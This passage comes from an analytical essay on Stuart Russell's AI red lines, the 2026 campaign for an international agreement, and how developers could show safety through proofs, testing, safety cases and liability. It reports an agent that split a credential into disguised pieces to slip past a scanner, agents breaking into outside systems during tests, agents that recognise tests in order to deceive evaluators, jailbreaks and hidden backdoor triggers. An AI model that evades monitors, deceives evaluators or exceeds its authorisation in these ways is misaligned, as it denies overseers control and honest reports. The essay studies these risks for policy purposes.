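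The eventual mandate would also need careful wording. In his testimony, Russell counts RLHF, the standard training on human ratings, as a special case of an assistance game, but he also describes it as a highly porous way of improving safety after the fact. Both statements can be true, since RLHF can fit the general mathematical framework while doing little to keep a chatbot uncertain about what people want. But the chatbots that companies already sell might satisfy a law that required only "an assistance game". To change anything, the law would have to explicitly require the uncertainty and the proof.

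### "Make AI safe or make safe AI?"

In his essay "Make AI safe or make safe AI?", Russell explains why he expects bans to change how companies design AI. The blog post *Red Lines* reproduces the essay with the blogger's objections. Russell quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing a plan to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area, and then work out how to make it safe. Russell calls this "precisely backwards".

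His reason is that developers do not know how a learned system produces its behaviour, so they cannot guarantee that the behaviour will stay within a limit. RLHF makes bad answers rarer but does not justify confidence that they will not occur. For example, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to reproduce its training data, yet users got it to release large amounts of it by asking it to repeat the word "poem" many times.

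The blogger objects that the Wright brothers had to learn to fly before anyone could make flying safe. This is a fair point about invention, and Russell thinks general-purpose AI still needs several conceptual breakthroughs. However, early pilots mostly risked their own lives, while Russell worries about irreversible mistakes that would affect everyone. His December proposal also restricts the release of unsafe systems rather than all research on them.

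Russell considers words like "safe" and "harm" too vague for a legal standard, so he wants the law to name particular behaviours that are obviously unacceptable. He compares this to nuclear regulation, which defines damage to a reactor's core. The operator must show that the expected time before such damage exceeds a set minimum. A regulator can then question the operator's assumptions, such as whether two tubes from the same manufacturer would fail independently.

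Whether a red line of this kind rules out a retrofit depends on how much confidence the law requires. Suppose a learned agent tries to copy itself once in a million tasks and a monitor stops 99 per cent of these attempts, so that the agent succeeds once in 100 million tasks. If the law allows one success in 10 million tasks, the company can comply by keeping the monitor. If the law allows only one in 10 billion, the monitor must let through a hundred times fewer attempts, or the company must build a system that cannot make them. Demonstrating such a low rate is a separate problem.

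A duty to demonstrate safety before release can also influence a company more than a fine. In the earlier example, the company kept a retrofit that usually escaped punishment. If it cannot sell the retrofitted system at all, it must either sell the redesign or sell nothing. Suppose the learned system would have earned $15 billion. With a competitiveness gap of $10 billion, the redesign earns $5 billion, or $4.6 billion after expected sanctions, so the company switches. But if the redesign cannot do the work, the company has nothing to sell.

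### Choosing the red lines

Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council developed the idea in the Forum's 2025 article *AI red lines*, which distinguishes bans on what people do with AI from bans on what AI systems do. The European Union's restrictions on AI video surveillance, for example, limit how people use a tool. A behavioural red line would forbid an AI agent to spy on someone through a webcam, even if doing so helped it carry out a legitimate request. Governments usually punish misuse after it happens, but they can also impose requirements on a machine before anyone uses it.

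The article gives three desirable properties of a red line. The prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be severe enough that people obviously find it unacceptable, and the ban should make sense in every place and context. Russell and his co-authors add that compliance should take much more than a simple output filter, which checks what a system produces and blocks forbidden material. They want the rules to improve safety engineering, but companies could satisfy an easy rule without learning anything.

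This last condition is unusual. If a cheap filter reliably prevented a harm, a regulator concerned only with that harm would have no reason to object. The condition makes sense only if the regulator is also trying to change how companies build AI. That aim is more ambitious and harder to justify to the companies that pay for the changes.

The article gives nine examples. AI systems must not copy themselves, break into computers, help people develop weapons of mass destruction, physically attack people, pretend to be human, defame real people, conduct unauthorised surveillance, reveal private information, or discriminate. Russell and his co-authors stress that they are not recommending all nine as law.

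Self-copying has all three properties. It leaves evidence, because the system's files arrive on another computer and start to run. Most people would be alarmed if a system did this without permission, and no country has an obvious interest in allowing it. The rule needs to mention permission because some coding agents routinely start more copies of the same model to share a task, and a flat ban could outlaw that.

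An output filter would also be a poor way to comply, because an agent could copy itself through a series of ordinary steps, such as renting a server, moving some files and starting a program. But a company that runs a model on its own computers could instead deny the model access to the files that contain it. This is ordinary computer security and leaves the model's objective unchanged. It would not work for an open-weight model, because the agent could download the files like anyone else. Even a red line that meets all the article's conditions might therefore put the most pressure on developers of open models and very little on other companies to build preference-uncertain agents.

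Weapons advice is harder to define, as the article acknowledges, because what counts as effective help depends on the user's intentions and knowledge. An explanation of how viruses spread could help a nurse control an outbreak or a trained biologist cause one. The reference to "malicious actors" in the article makes this harder, because a system would have to judge who is asking as well as what it is telling them.

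Developers could also try to comply with a ban on weapons advice by using an output filter, because the harm comes from the text itself. But without an exact definition of dangerous advice, no developer could prove that the filter catches all of it. This is a serious problem for Russell's approach. He told the Senate about an experiment in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. A red line against such help could prevent far more harm than one against defamation, but it is much harder to prove that a system complies with it.

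Russell's essay suggests a partial solution: rules that software can check, even if they cover only some of the behaviour that a reasonable person would condemn. A legislature could, for instance, ban instructions for making specific substances and leave other cases to human judgement. In a report of March 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing ways that people might misuse AI in its field. Such a list makes proof more feasible, but the proof would not cover a dangerous substance missing from the list.

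### The Global Call and its deadline

Scientists from rival countries had already agreed on some of these limits. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, issued a statement in Beijing in 2024. The statement called for red lines, including restrictions on systems able to copy or develop themselves without human oversight.

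In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists ten Nobel laureates among more than 200 signatories. Russell's research centre at Berkeley organised the campaign with two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but their chief executives did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

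The campaign leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. Its website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, suggests several limits on uses, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It also suggests four limits on behaviour, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, unauthorised self-copying or self-improvement, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down. A treaty would set the rules, national regulators would license and audit advanced systems, and an international body would check compliance. The campaign wants limits that inspectors can verify but does not demand mathematical proofs, so a government could do everything the campaign asks and still accept a well-tested retrofit.

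By late November 2026, governments had not reached the agreement. The organisers had met diplomats from more than 20 countries and held six workshops in six months. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes one of these workshops, which brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. The organisers say that participants in every workshop identified the same six areas of risk. The organisers had hoped that by the end of the year either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing governments would start them.

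Governments came closest with a joint statement in September by 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement called for mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The statement is not binding, and the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. A week later, American technology companies signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

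Negotiations on autonomous weapons, another of the campaign's suggested red lines, also stalled. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the talks required unanimity, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that countries gave themselves two more years to develop proposals, which may end up voluntary.

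On 24 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to create a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Like Russell, he compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His deadline is almost a year later than the campaign's.

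The next day, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia proposed the draft, which covers only civilian AI and calls for wider access to the technology and for measures against monopoly. The draft has little to do with red lines. The full General Assembly was due to consider it in December.

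The campaign describes red lines on its website as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. The events of 2026 count against this, at least for binding rules. Goldberg observes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that governments may agree that AI poses risks but see those risks very differently, particularly between richer and poorer countries. Agreement among experts at a workshop is a much smaller achievement than agreement among states that would have to submit to inspection.

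### Would a ban on intrusion have helped in 2026?

In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories entered outside computer systems without permission, sometimes while their makers were testing them. The 22 leaders mentioned such incidents in their September statement. Russell had put intrusion on his list of unacceptable behaviours three years earlier, so these incidents are a useful test of his proposal. The effect of a ban would have depended on its wording.

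| Proposal | What it would prohibit | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, July 2023 | Infiltrating other computer systems | Mainly after a violation, by removing the system from the market |
| Russell, December 2023 | The same | Before release, through a required proof, and after a violation |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Any unauthorised access to a computer system | Before deployment and after a violation |
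| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2026 example | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | At release |

The Global Call's example would probably not have covered a break-in at an ordinary company during a test, because the developer had not released the agent and the target was not critical infrastructure. The World Economic Forum's wording would have covered it. Russell's lists would have covered the behaviour too, but removal from the market has no effect on a model that has not reached it. A licensing system would have given a regulator more power, because the regulator could have suspended the licence of a company that lost control of its tests.

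A ban would also have filled a gap in legal responsibility. Computer crime laws generally punish people who break in deliberately, but a developer whose agent strays outside a test may not have intended any break-in. A behavioural red line applies whether or not anyone asked the agent to break in.

The cheapest way to comply would have been to isolate the tests properly and watch for attempts to get out. This retrofit might have prevented some of the incidents, but it would not be enough for a commercial agent that needs the internet to do its job. A company could send all of such an agent's traffic through a small program that connects only to approved computers, and try to prove that the program works correctly. As with the formal oracle, the guarantee would hold whatever the learned agent did. But it would not stop the agent from misusing an approved computer, for instance by guessing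 another user's password.

A strict ban on intrusion might encourage companies to build something provable without encouraging them to build an agent that is uncertain about human preferences. Such an agent would not protect outsiders anyway if it served only its owner.

A ban also has no effect unless someone enforces it. David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, complains that people keep naming red lines in advance and then do nothing when AI systems cross them. Russell's rule of immediate withdrawal would leave regulators less room to ignore a violation. It would also mean shutting down a product that millions of people might depend on, perhaps after a single failure, which a government could find very difficult.

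### Objections to red lines

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that AI will surpass people soon, but in *AI red lines* he says he signed the Global Call because governments have done too little about the risks. A commenter on his newsletter suspected that it would be hard to define clear, enforceable red lines without also ruling out good uses of AI such as self-driving cars.

The wording of existing proposals shows that this worry is reasonable. The World Economic Forum article says that AI systems must not autonomously inflict physical harm, which could describe a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. Russell's Senate testimony suggests a narrower rule, that no computer may control a physical device designed to inflict harm, which would cover an armed security camera but not cars. Careful drafting can solve some of these problems, but weapons advice shows that it will not solve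 them all.

The commenter also suspected that the few workable red lines, perhaps including a ban on self-copying, would cover only a small part of the danger. Russell agrees that a system could stay within every red line and still cause harm, but he replies that companies will have to learn to predict and control their systems, and that this skill will help with other harms. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, instead wants red lines to apply to the precursors of dangerous systems, and says this is why the campaign included self-improvement.

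Russell's reply is plausible only for some methods of compliance. A company that learns to predict what a neural network will do can use that knowledge to prevent manipulation or fraud as well as self-copying, but a company can also comply with the rule by locking away the model's files, which teaches it almost nothing about the model. Segerie's answer does not depend on such side effects, but it requires regulators to recognise a dangerous precursor, and Russell told the Senate that nobody can yet define that class of systems.

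Others object that requiring proof of safety amounts to banning advanced AI. Russell largely accepts this. At the launch of the Global Call, The Verge Today reported, he said that companies could comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe. He compared them to the developers of nuclear power. In his view, a company that cannot show that its product is safe has no right to sell it, and regulators already apply this rule to new medicines.

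However, the red lines in Russell's testimony would apply to every AI system, including those far short of AGI. He told the Senate that systems that defame real people cannot stay on the market, and cited ChatGPT's false accusations against an American law professor and an Australian mayor. Taken literally, his rule would have removed ChatGPT from the market in 2023. He also said there was no obvious way to fix the core problems of language models except to abandon them, in their present form, as a route to general-purpose AI.

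The objection is much weaker for self-copying, because a company that runs its model on its own computers can probably come close to complying already. Legislators could avoid being accused of banning AI by choosing only red lines that existing products can meet, but companies would then have little reason to redesign those products.

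## Can developers demonstrate safety before deployment?

Russell's plan requires developers to show, before release, that a system will stay within its limits. They can offer four grades of evidence. The strongest is a formal proof that the system cannot break a stated rule. The second is a quantified risk bound, such as a demonstration that violations occur in fewer than one task in ten million. The third is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The weakest is a pass on a fixed set of tests. Most leading AI products could probably meet a law that required only tests, but no general-purpose assistant could meet one that required a proof that it does no harm.

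### What a proof would cover

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose 17 authors include Russell, describes three components that the top grade would involve. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

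One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Suppose a laboratory lets an AI agent order DNA from one. The specification is that the machine never prints a sequence on a list of dangerous ones. The world model is that the machine prints exactly the letters a small control program sends it, and that nothing else can control it. The program compares every stretch of an order with the list and rejects the order if any stretch matches. The verifier has to prove that the program does this correctly for every possible order. As with the formal oracle, the proof doesn't depend on how the agent works, so the agent can be a learned system.

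But the agent could order two harmless fragments and persuade a technician to join them. The proof would still be correct, because it covers only what the machine prints, not what people do with the results. To rule this out, the world model would have to include the laboratory, its staff and perhaps other laboratories' machines. A proof's guarantee depends on its world model, which has to cover more of the world when the law is meant to prevent broader harms.

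Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They first reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved within the model will hold in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, this bound is 99.9 per cent for a thousand steps but only 37 per cent for a million. Someone also has to establish ε by means other than proof.

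They also argue that an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could plan reliably, which would mean that accurate models of the world are possible. This is true, but a model inside a neural network is no use to a regulator who cannot read it. The paper concedes that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or readability. It argues more convincingly, in its last reply, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

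The paper suggests handling human behaviour by listing everything people might do and proving that the specification holds in every case. This works for the DNA machine, which refuses a dangerous order whoever places it, but not for a proof that an AI is beneficial, which requires a model of how a person's actions relate to her wishes. If she might do anything for any reason, an AI that is uncertain about her preferences can learn nothing about them by watching her. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the assistance game as a possible source of specifications, with "provably beneficial" as the property to prove, and note that it may need assumptions about how actions relate to wishes. The guarantee Russell most wants therefore depends on modelling human behaviour, which is especially hard.

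### Verifying networks and code

A trained network is much harder to verify than a small program that monitors it. A network is a long chain of simple calculations, many of which replace negative numbers with zero. For example, a tiny network might take a number x between 0 and 2 and return max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). Its output always lies between 0 and 1. A fast verifier that bounds each term separately places the first between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so it can guarantee only that the output lies between −1 and 2. This guarantee is true but too loose to be useful, and such guarantees tend to get looser with each layer.

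An exact verifier could instead treat each combination of zero and positive parts as a separate case, which gives at most four cases here. But each extra unit can double that number, so 300 units can produce more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. Better methods skip most of the cases, but large language models have millions of such units.

Even a perfect verifier would need a precisely specified property to check. Engineers can specify the region in which a drone must stay, and Dalrymple and colleagues point to existing guarantees of this kind. Nobody can define harmful advice that precisely, for the same reasons that a red line on weapons advice is hard to draft.

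AI-written code is more promising, because a program can be checkable even when the network that wrote it is not. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system translates software from the programming language C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain security flaws, and the world model covers the inputs the program will receive and what an attacker can do. By 2024 researchers had solved some simple cases, involving programs that compute an answer and change nothing else, but the general problem was still open.

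Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of the verification, which now takes scarce experts a long time even for fairly simple software. People would not have to trust the AI or understand its proofs, since a program of a few hundred lines can check them. If this made proofs easy to produce, companies could put verified gates around many of the things their learned agents use. Dalrymple and colleagues say their approach could plausibly remain competitive with AI that has no guarantees. That is believable for a gated agent, which keeps most of its abilities, but it is still only a hope for a general assistant with a proof of benefit.

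NASA's Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design a system for it. This is a good reason to expect a proof requirement to favour redesign, since provability is hard to add to a finished network. But a company can design only the gate for verification and leave the agent unchanged.

### How much testing a risk bound needs

If a developer cannot prove that failures never happen, it might try to show that they are extremely rare. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, if n is large. A developer that sees no failures in n trials can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

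Suppose a law allowed each system a one in 100 million chance per year of escaping human control. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that a system met this limit, the developer would need about 300 million system-years without an escape. If it ran 10,000 copies for a year and none escaped, it could claim only that the annual risk was below about 3 in 10,000, which is 30,000 times the legal limit.

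Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

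Their paper allows an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. AI agents may partly qualify, because developers can run thousands of simulated tasks at once. A developer would need 30 million simulated tasks without a failure to show that an agent copies itself less than once in 10 million tasks, the looser limit in the earlier example. At a dollar per task, the tests would cost $30 million, which a large company could afford. Testing for a limit of one in 10 billion would cost $30 billion.

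Butler and Finelli warn, however, that testers also have to determine whether each result was correct. Checking an agent's overnight work could take hours. Even a very low rate of violations per task can be too high for a popular product. At one violation in 10 million tasks, an agent that performed a billion tasks a day would cause 100 violations a day. Society might tolerate 100 rude messages a day, but not 100 cases of help with a pandemic pathogen.

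Companies usually fix the faults they find and test again. Butler and Finelli tried to predict a system's eventual reliability from its rate of improvement during this process, using data from an older experiment. As programmers removed bugs from one program, its failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required reliability, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

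Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly finds that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Failures that are not random

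The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one prompt in a trillion defeats an assistant's safeguards. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but someone looking for it might find it and post it online, and thousands of people could use it the next day. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT's evaluators studied it in detail for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. They add that someone could plant a trigger for bad behaviour in a model and use cryptography to make the trigger extremely hard to detect.

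The earlier example of a monitor that stops 99 per cent of self-copying attempts assumed that it was equally likely to catch every attempt, but an agent can change its approach to evade a monitor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that did this. After a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, the agent split the credential into disguised pieces and put them back together later, so the scanner never scanned the whole credential.

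A monitor might stop 99 per cent of careless attempts but far fewer careful ones. Butler and Finelli make a similar objection to running several versions of a program side by side, because experiments cannot show that the versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. A developer that multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards to show that it meets a legal limit is also assuming that they fail independently.

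### What a safety case adds

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument can draw on proofs, test results and facts about how people will use the system. For example, a company might argue that an agent cannot copy itself out of a data centre by showing that the agent cannot read its own files, that all its traffic passes through a verified gate, and that guards respond to alarms within a minute. An inspector can then challenge each claim separately.

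A duty to provide a safety case would leave the choice of design open, because the developer chooses how to argue that the system is safe. *Safety Cases Explained* counts this choice of argument as an advantage, since different kinds of system can meet the same objective in different ways. The maker of a preference-uncertain agent could begin with the theorem that the agent defers and add evidence that the theorem's assumptions hold. The maker of a learned system could rely on containment and monitoring.

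In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models should continue without structured safety documents. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that developers would struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

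Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep them in isolated computer environments, and monitor them as they work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team must look for holes in the argument and write a dissent, and that each senior reviewer can veto the training run. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alarm in time.

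The dissent is a sensible safeguard, since the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. But the reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI, and the guidelines cover training rather than release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the plan is enough but thinks it would be a great improvement on current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

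In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. It also said that OpenAI could not yet fully rely on its models to behave as intended, so it trained the most advanced ones without live internet access. This makes it easier to argue that training is safe, because an inspector can check a model's isolation more easily than how it will behave. Nearly all the safeguards in the argument are retrofits, added to an existing design. After release, a useful agent may need the internet, and OpenAI says that the model's own behaviour then matters more. The safety argument is therefore strongest before the product can do most of what customers want.

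### Agents that recognise a test

A fixed set of tests is relatively cheap and lets a regulator compare companies. But OpenAI found that its tests had missed several kinds of misbehaviour in an agent built to work for long periods, and concluded, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The company turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews an agent's whole course of action.

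In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, which Russell also co-authored, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that no test will be good enough for some future systems. They focus on long-term planning agents, which work out plans over long periods to achieve a goal. Such an agent may achieve its goal more effectively by deceiving people and evading their control. If it recognises a test in which it cannot get away with this, it has a reason to behave well until the test is over. A test in which it could get away with this would be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

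A regulator would learn very little from a pass if a deceptive agent can usually recognise the test. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent is deceptive. A safe agent passes 99 per cent of the time, and a deceptive one passes 95 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the agent is deceptive falls only to 0.095/(0.095 + 0.891), or 9.6 per cent. Repeating the test a million times may not help, because an agent that has recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

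Tests can still reveal problems in some of today's systems. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. This suggests that requiring models to pass tests would keep some bad ones off the market, even if a pass were weak evidence of safety. It does not refute Cohen and colleagues, whose argument is about more capable agents.

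The proposal could also cover the designs that Russell favours, because a very capable assistance-game agent maximises a sum of future rewards and so would be a long-term planning agent too. A ban would need to exempt agents with an acceptable proof of safety, or it would remove the incentive to build them.

### The drug model

A company cannot sell a new drug until a government agency has approved it. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider the same requirement for the most advanced AI, although it recommends several preparatory steps first. It notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI.

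The 3/n rule also applies to drug trials. If 3,000 patients take a medicine and it kills none of them, the trial supports only the claim that the death rate is below about one in 1,000. Regulators can accept such a weak bound because each medicine has a stated use against which they can weigh its risks. A doctor who sees a bad reaction can stop the treatment, and the reaction usually harms only the patient. The molecule also stays the same after approval and cannot detect that it is in a trial.

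A general-purpose agent has no single use whose benefits an agency could weigh against its risks. Its developer may update it within weeks of approval, and one escaped copy could harm people who never chose to use it. Instead of approving an agent for general use, an agency could approve AI for one use at a time, as the FDA does with medical devices. Customers would lose some of the flexibility that makes learned systems attractive. But companies that want to sell agents designed to be uncertain about human preferences would benefit, because those agents are closest to competitive on narrow tasks. Narrow tasks are also the easiest for an agency to define.

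### Is the duty a ban in disguise?

Russell accepts that a duty nobody can meet works like a ban. He is right that the makers of medicines and reactors must also demonstrate safety first, but they do not provide the top grade of evidence. Drug makers rely on trials. Butler and Finelli's figures imply that testing cannot have shown that airliners' flight software meets its required failure rate, so aviation regulators must rely on something else, such as careful design and review. Reactor operators do estimate very small probabilities, but they can calculate them from parts whose physics is understood, and nobody has a comparable theory of large neural networks.

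A law that held AI developers to the standard of other industries would require a good safety case, with numbers for whatever could be measured. This would be demanding but would not amount to a ban. The objection that the requirement is effectively a ban is correct for a law that demands proof of general safety, at least until someone invents a system that can pass.

According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. A permanent ban would give companies less reason to research safe designs than a duty to demonstrate safety would. Suppose a system that met the safety standard would earn $15 billion. A research programme with a one in ten chance of producing it would be worth up to $1.5 billion under the duty and nothing under the ban. But the duty encourages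 this research only if the company believes the government will keep the standard high. If the company expects the government to lower the standard, lobbying may be a better investment than research.

The history of bridges gives some support to each side. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. In 1870, a strict duty to demonstrate safety might have saved many lives, but it might also have prevented engineers from learning from their mistakes. Each collapse was a local disaster, however, and Russell worries about failures with wider effects.

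By the end of November 2026, two leading developers were asking for a duty of this general kind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with the ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably. OpenAI said that pausing its own work in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that common standards would let companies be careful without falling behind. The competitiveness gap provides the same reason for regulation, but OpenAI is applying it to retrofits.

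On the same day, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that companies not train or deploy more capable systems until they meet corresponding safety standards, as Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. He rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Neither proposal specifies how much evidence is sufficient, and that threshold determines whether the duty is a formality, a real constraint or a ban.

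The burden of proof matters as much as the safety standard. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let the government block a model if it determined that the model was an imminent risk to more than 50 people or could cause over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Suppose a year of testing shows only that a model's risk of disaster is between zero and 3 in 10,000. That evidence would keep the model off the market if the developer had to demonstrate a risk below one in 100 million, but not if the government had to demonstrate that the danger was imminent.

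### Who could pass today?

| What the law asks for | Learned system | Preference-uncertain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a general assistant is beneficial | No: nobody can state the property exactly or verify the network | No: the proofs cover small games and assume a model of the person |
| Proof of one narrow limit, such as what a gate lets through | Yes, if engineers design and verify the gate | Yes, with the same gate |
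| Quantified risk bound | Only for moderate rates, and only if nobody provokes the failures | The same, on a few narrow tasks |
| Safety case | Plausible during isolated training, harder after release | Plausible on a narrow task, with little evidence so far about real users |
| A fixed set of tests | Often | Only on tasks that it can do |

Learned systems can meet any level of demonstrated safety that preference-uncertain agents can, and they do more useful work. A duty to demonstrate safety would therefore give companies little reason to switch to preference-uncertain agents now. Its most likely effect on design would be more verified gates and stronger containment around learned systems.

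A regulator could require developers to explain why an agent will still accept correction once it has left its container. The developer of a preference-uncertain agent could cite the off-switch theorem, while the developer of a learned system could offer little beyond its good behaviour in tests. If the agent is 95 per cent sure of its actions, the simple version of the theorem applies only if people err less than 5 per cent of the time, and 60 trials without an error would be enough to support that claim. Researchers could measure this error rate in an afternoon, whereas the rate they would have to measure without the theorem is far too small to measure.

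The developer would still have to show that its trained network behaves as the theorem describes, which nobody can yet do for a large network. Users might also turn out to be poor at stopping dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of them, and an agent that expected so little help from its user would gain very little by waiting for her answer.

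## Could liability make the safer design pay?

A duty to demonstrate safety applies before release, and liability applies afterwards. A court orders a company to pay for the harm its product caused, and the company decides for itself how to avoid having to pay again.

Liability rules differ in when a company must pay for harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Under product liability, it pays if a defect caused the harm, and many US courts treat a design as defective only if the claimant can describe a safer one. All these rules give companies a reason to add safeguards to learned systems, but some reward inventing a better design much more than others.

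### What a careful company owes

The best-known formula for negligence comes from the American judge Learned Hand. Under it, a company has a duty to take any precaution whose burden, B, is less than the expected loss it prevents, PL, where P is the reduction in the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss.

In the earlier example, a redesign costs $9 billion more than a retrofit and cuts the chance of harm from 10 to 2 per cent. Under Hand's formula, the company owes its customers the redesign only if 9 < 0.08L, where L is the victims' loss in billions of dollars, so the loss must exceed $112.5 billion. This threshold equals the fine that would have made the company switch, because Hand's formula is the company's own calculation with the victims' loss in place of the fine.

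By the same formula, the company has a duty to retrofit once the harm exceeds $5 billion. Between $5 billion and $112.5 billion, a careful company adds the safeguard and does nothing more. If the remaining 10 per cent risk leads to harm, the victims bear the loss.

A claimant could object that most of the $9 billion is lost profit. If customers leave for a rival with a more capable system, the rival gains some of what the company loses, so the redesign costs society less than it costs the company. If $6 billion of the $9 billion moved to a rival, the threshold would fall to $3 billion/0.08, or $37.5 billion. But those customers would then face the rival's risks, so the redesign would also prevent less harm.

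### Who gains from inventing a safer design

Strict liability doesn't lower the threshold of $112.5 billion in harm above which the redesign costs less than the retrofit. If an accident would cause $50 billion in harm, the retrofit costs the company $6 billion ($1 billion upfront and $5 billion in expected damages), while the redesign costs $11 billion ($10 billion upfront and $1 billion in expected damages). The company still chooses the retrofit, but now it pays for the accidents that the retrofit fails to prevent.

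The difference between negligence and strict liability matters most before the redesign exists. Suppose the harm would be $200 billion. Under negligence, a company with a good retrofit spends $1 billion and owes no damages, because no better option was available. Once someone invents the redesign, the company has a duty to its customers to use it, and its cost rises to $10 billion. Under strict liability, the company starts with an expected cost of $21 billion ($1 billion for the retrofit plus $20 billion in expected damages), and the invention cuts this to $14 billion ($10 billion for the redesign plus $4 billion in expected damages).

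| Rule | Company's cost before the redesign exists ($ billion) | Cost afterwards | Effect of the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
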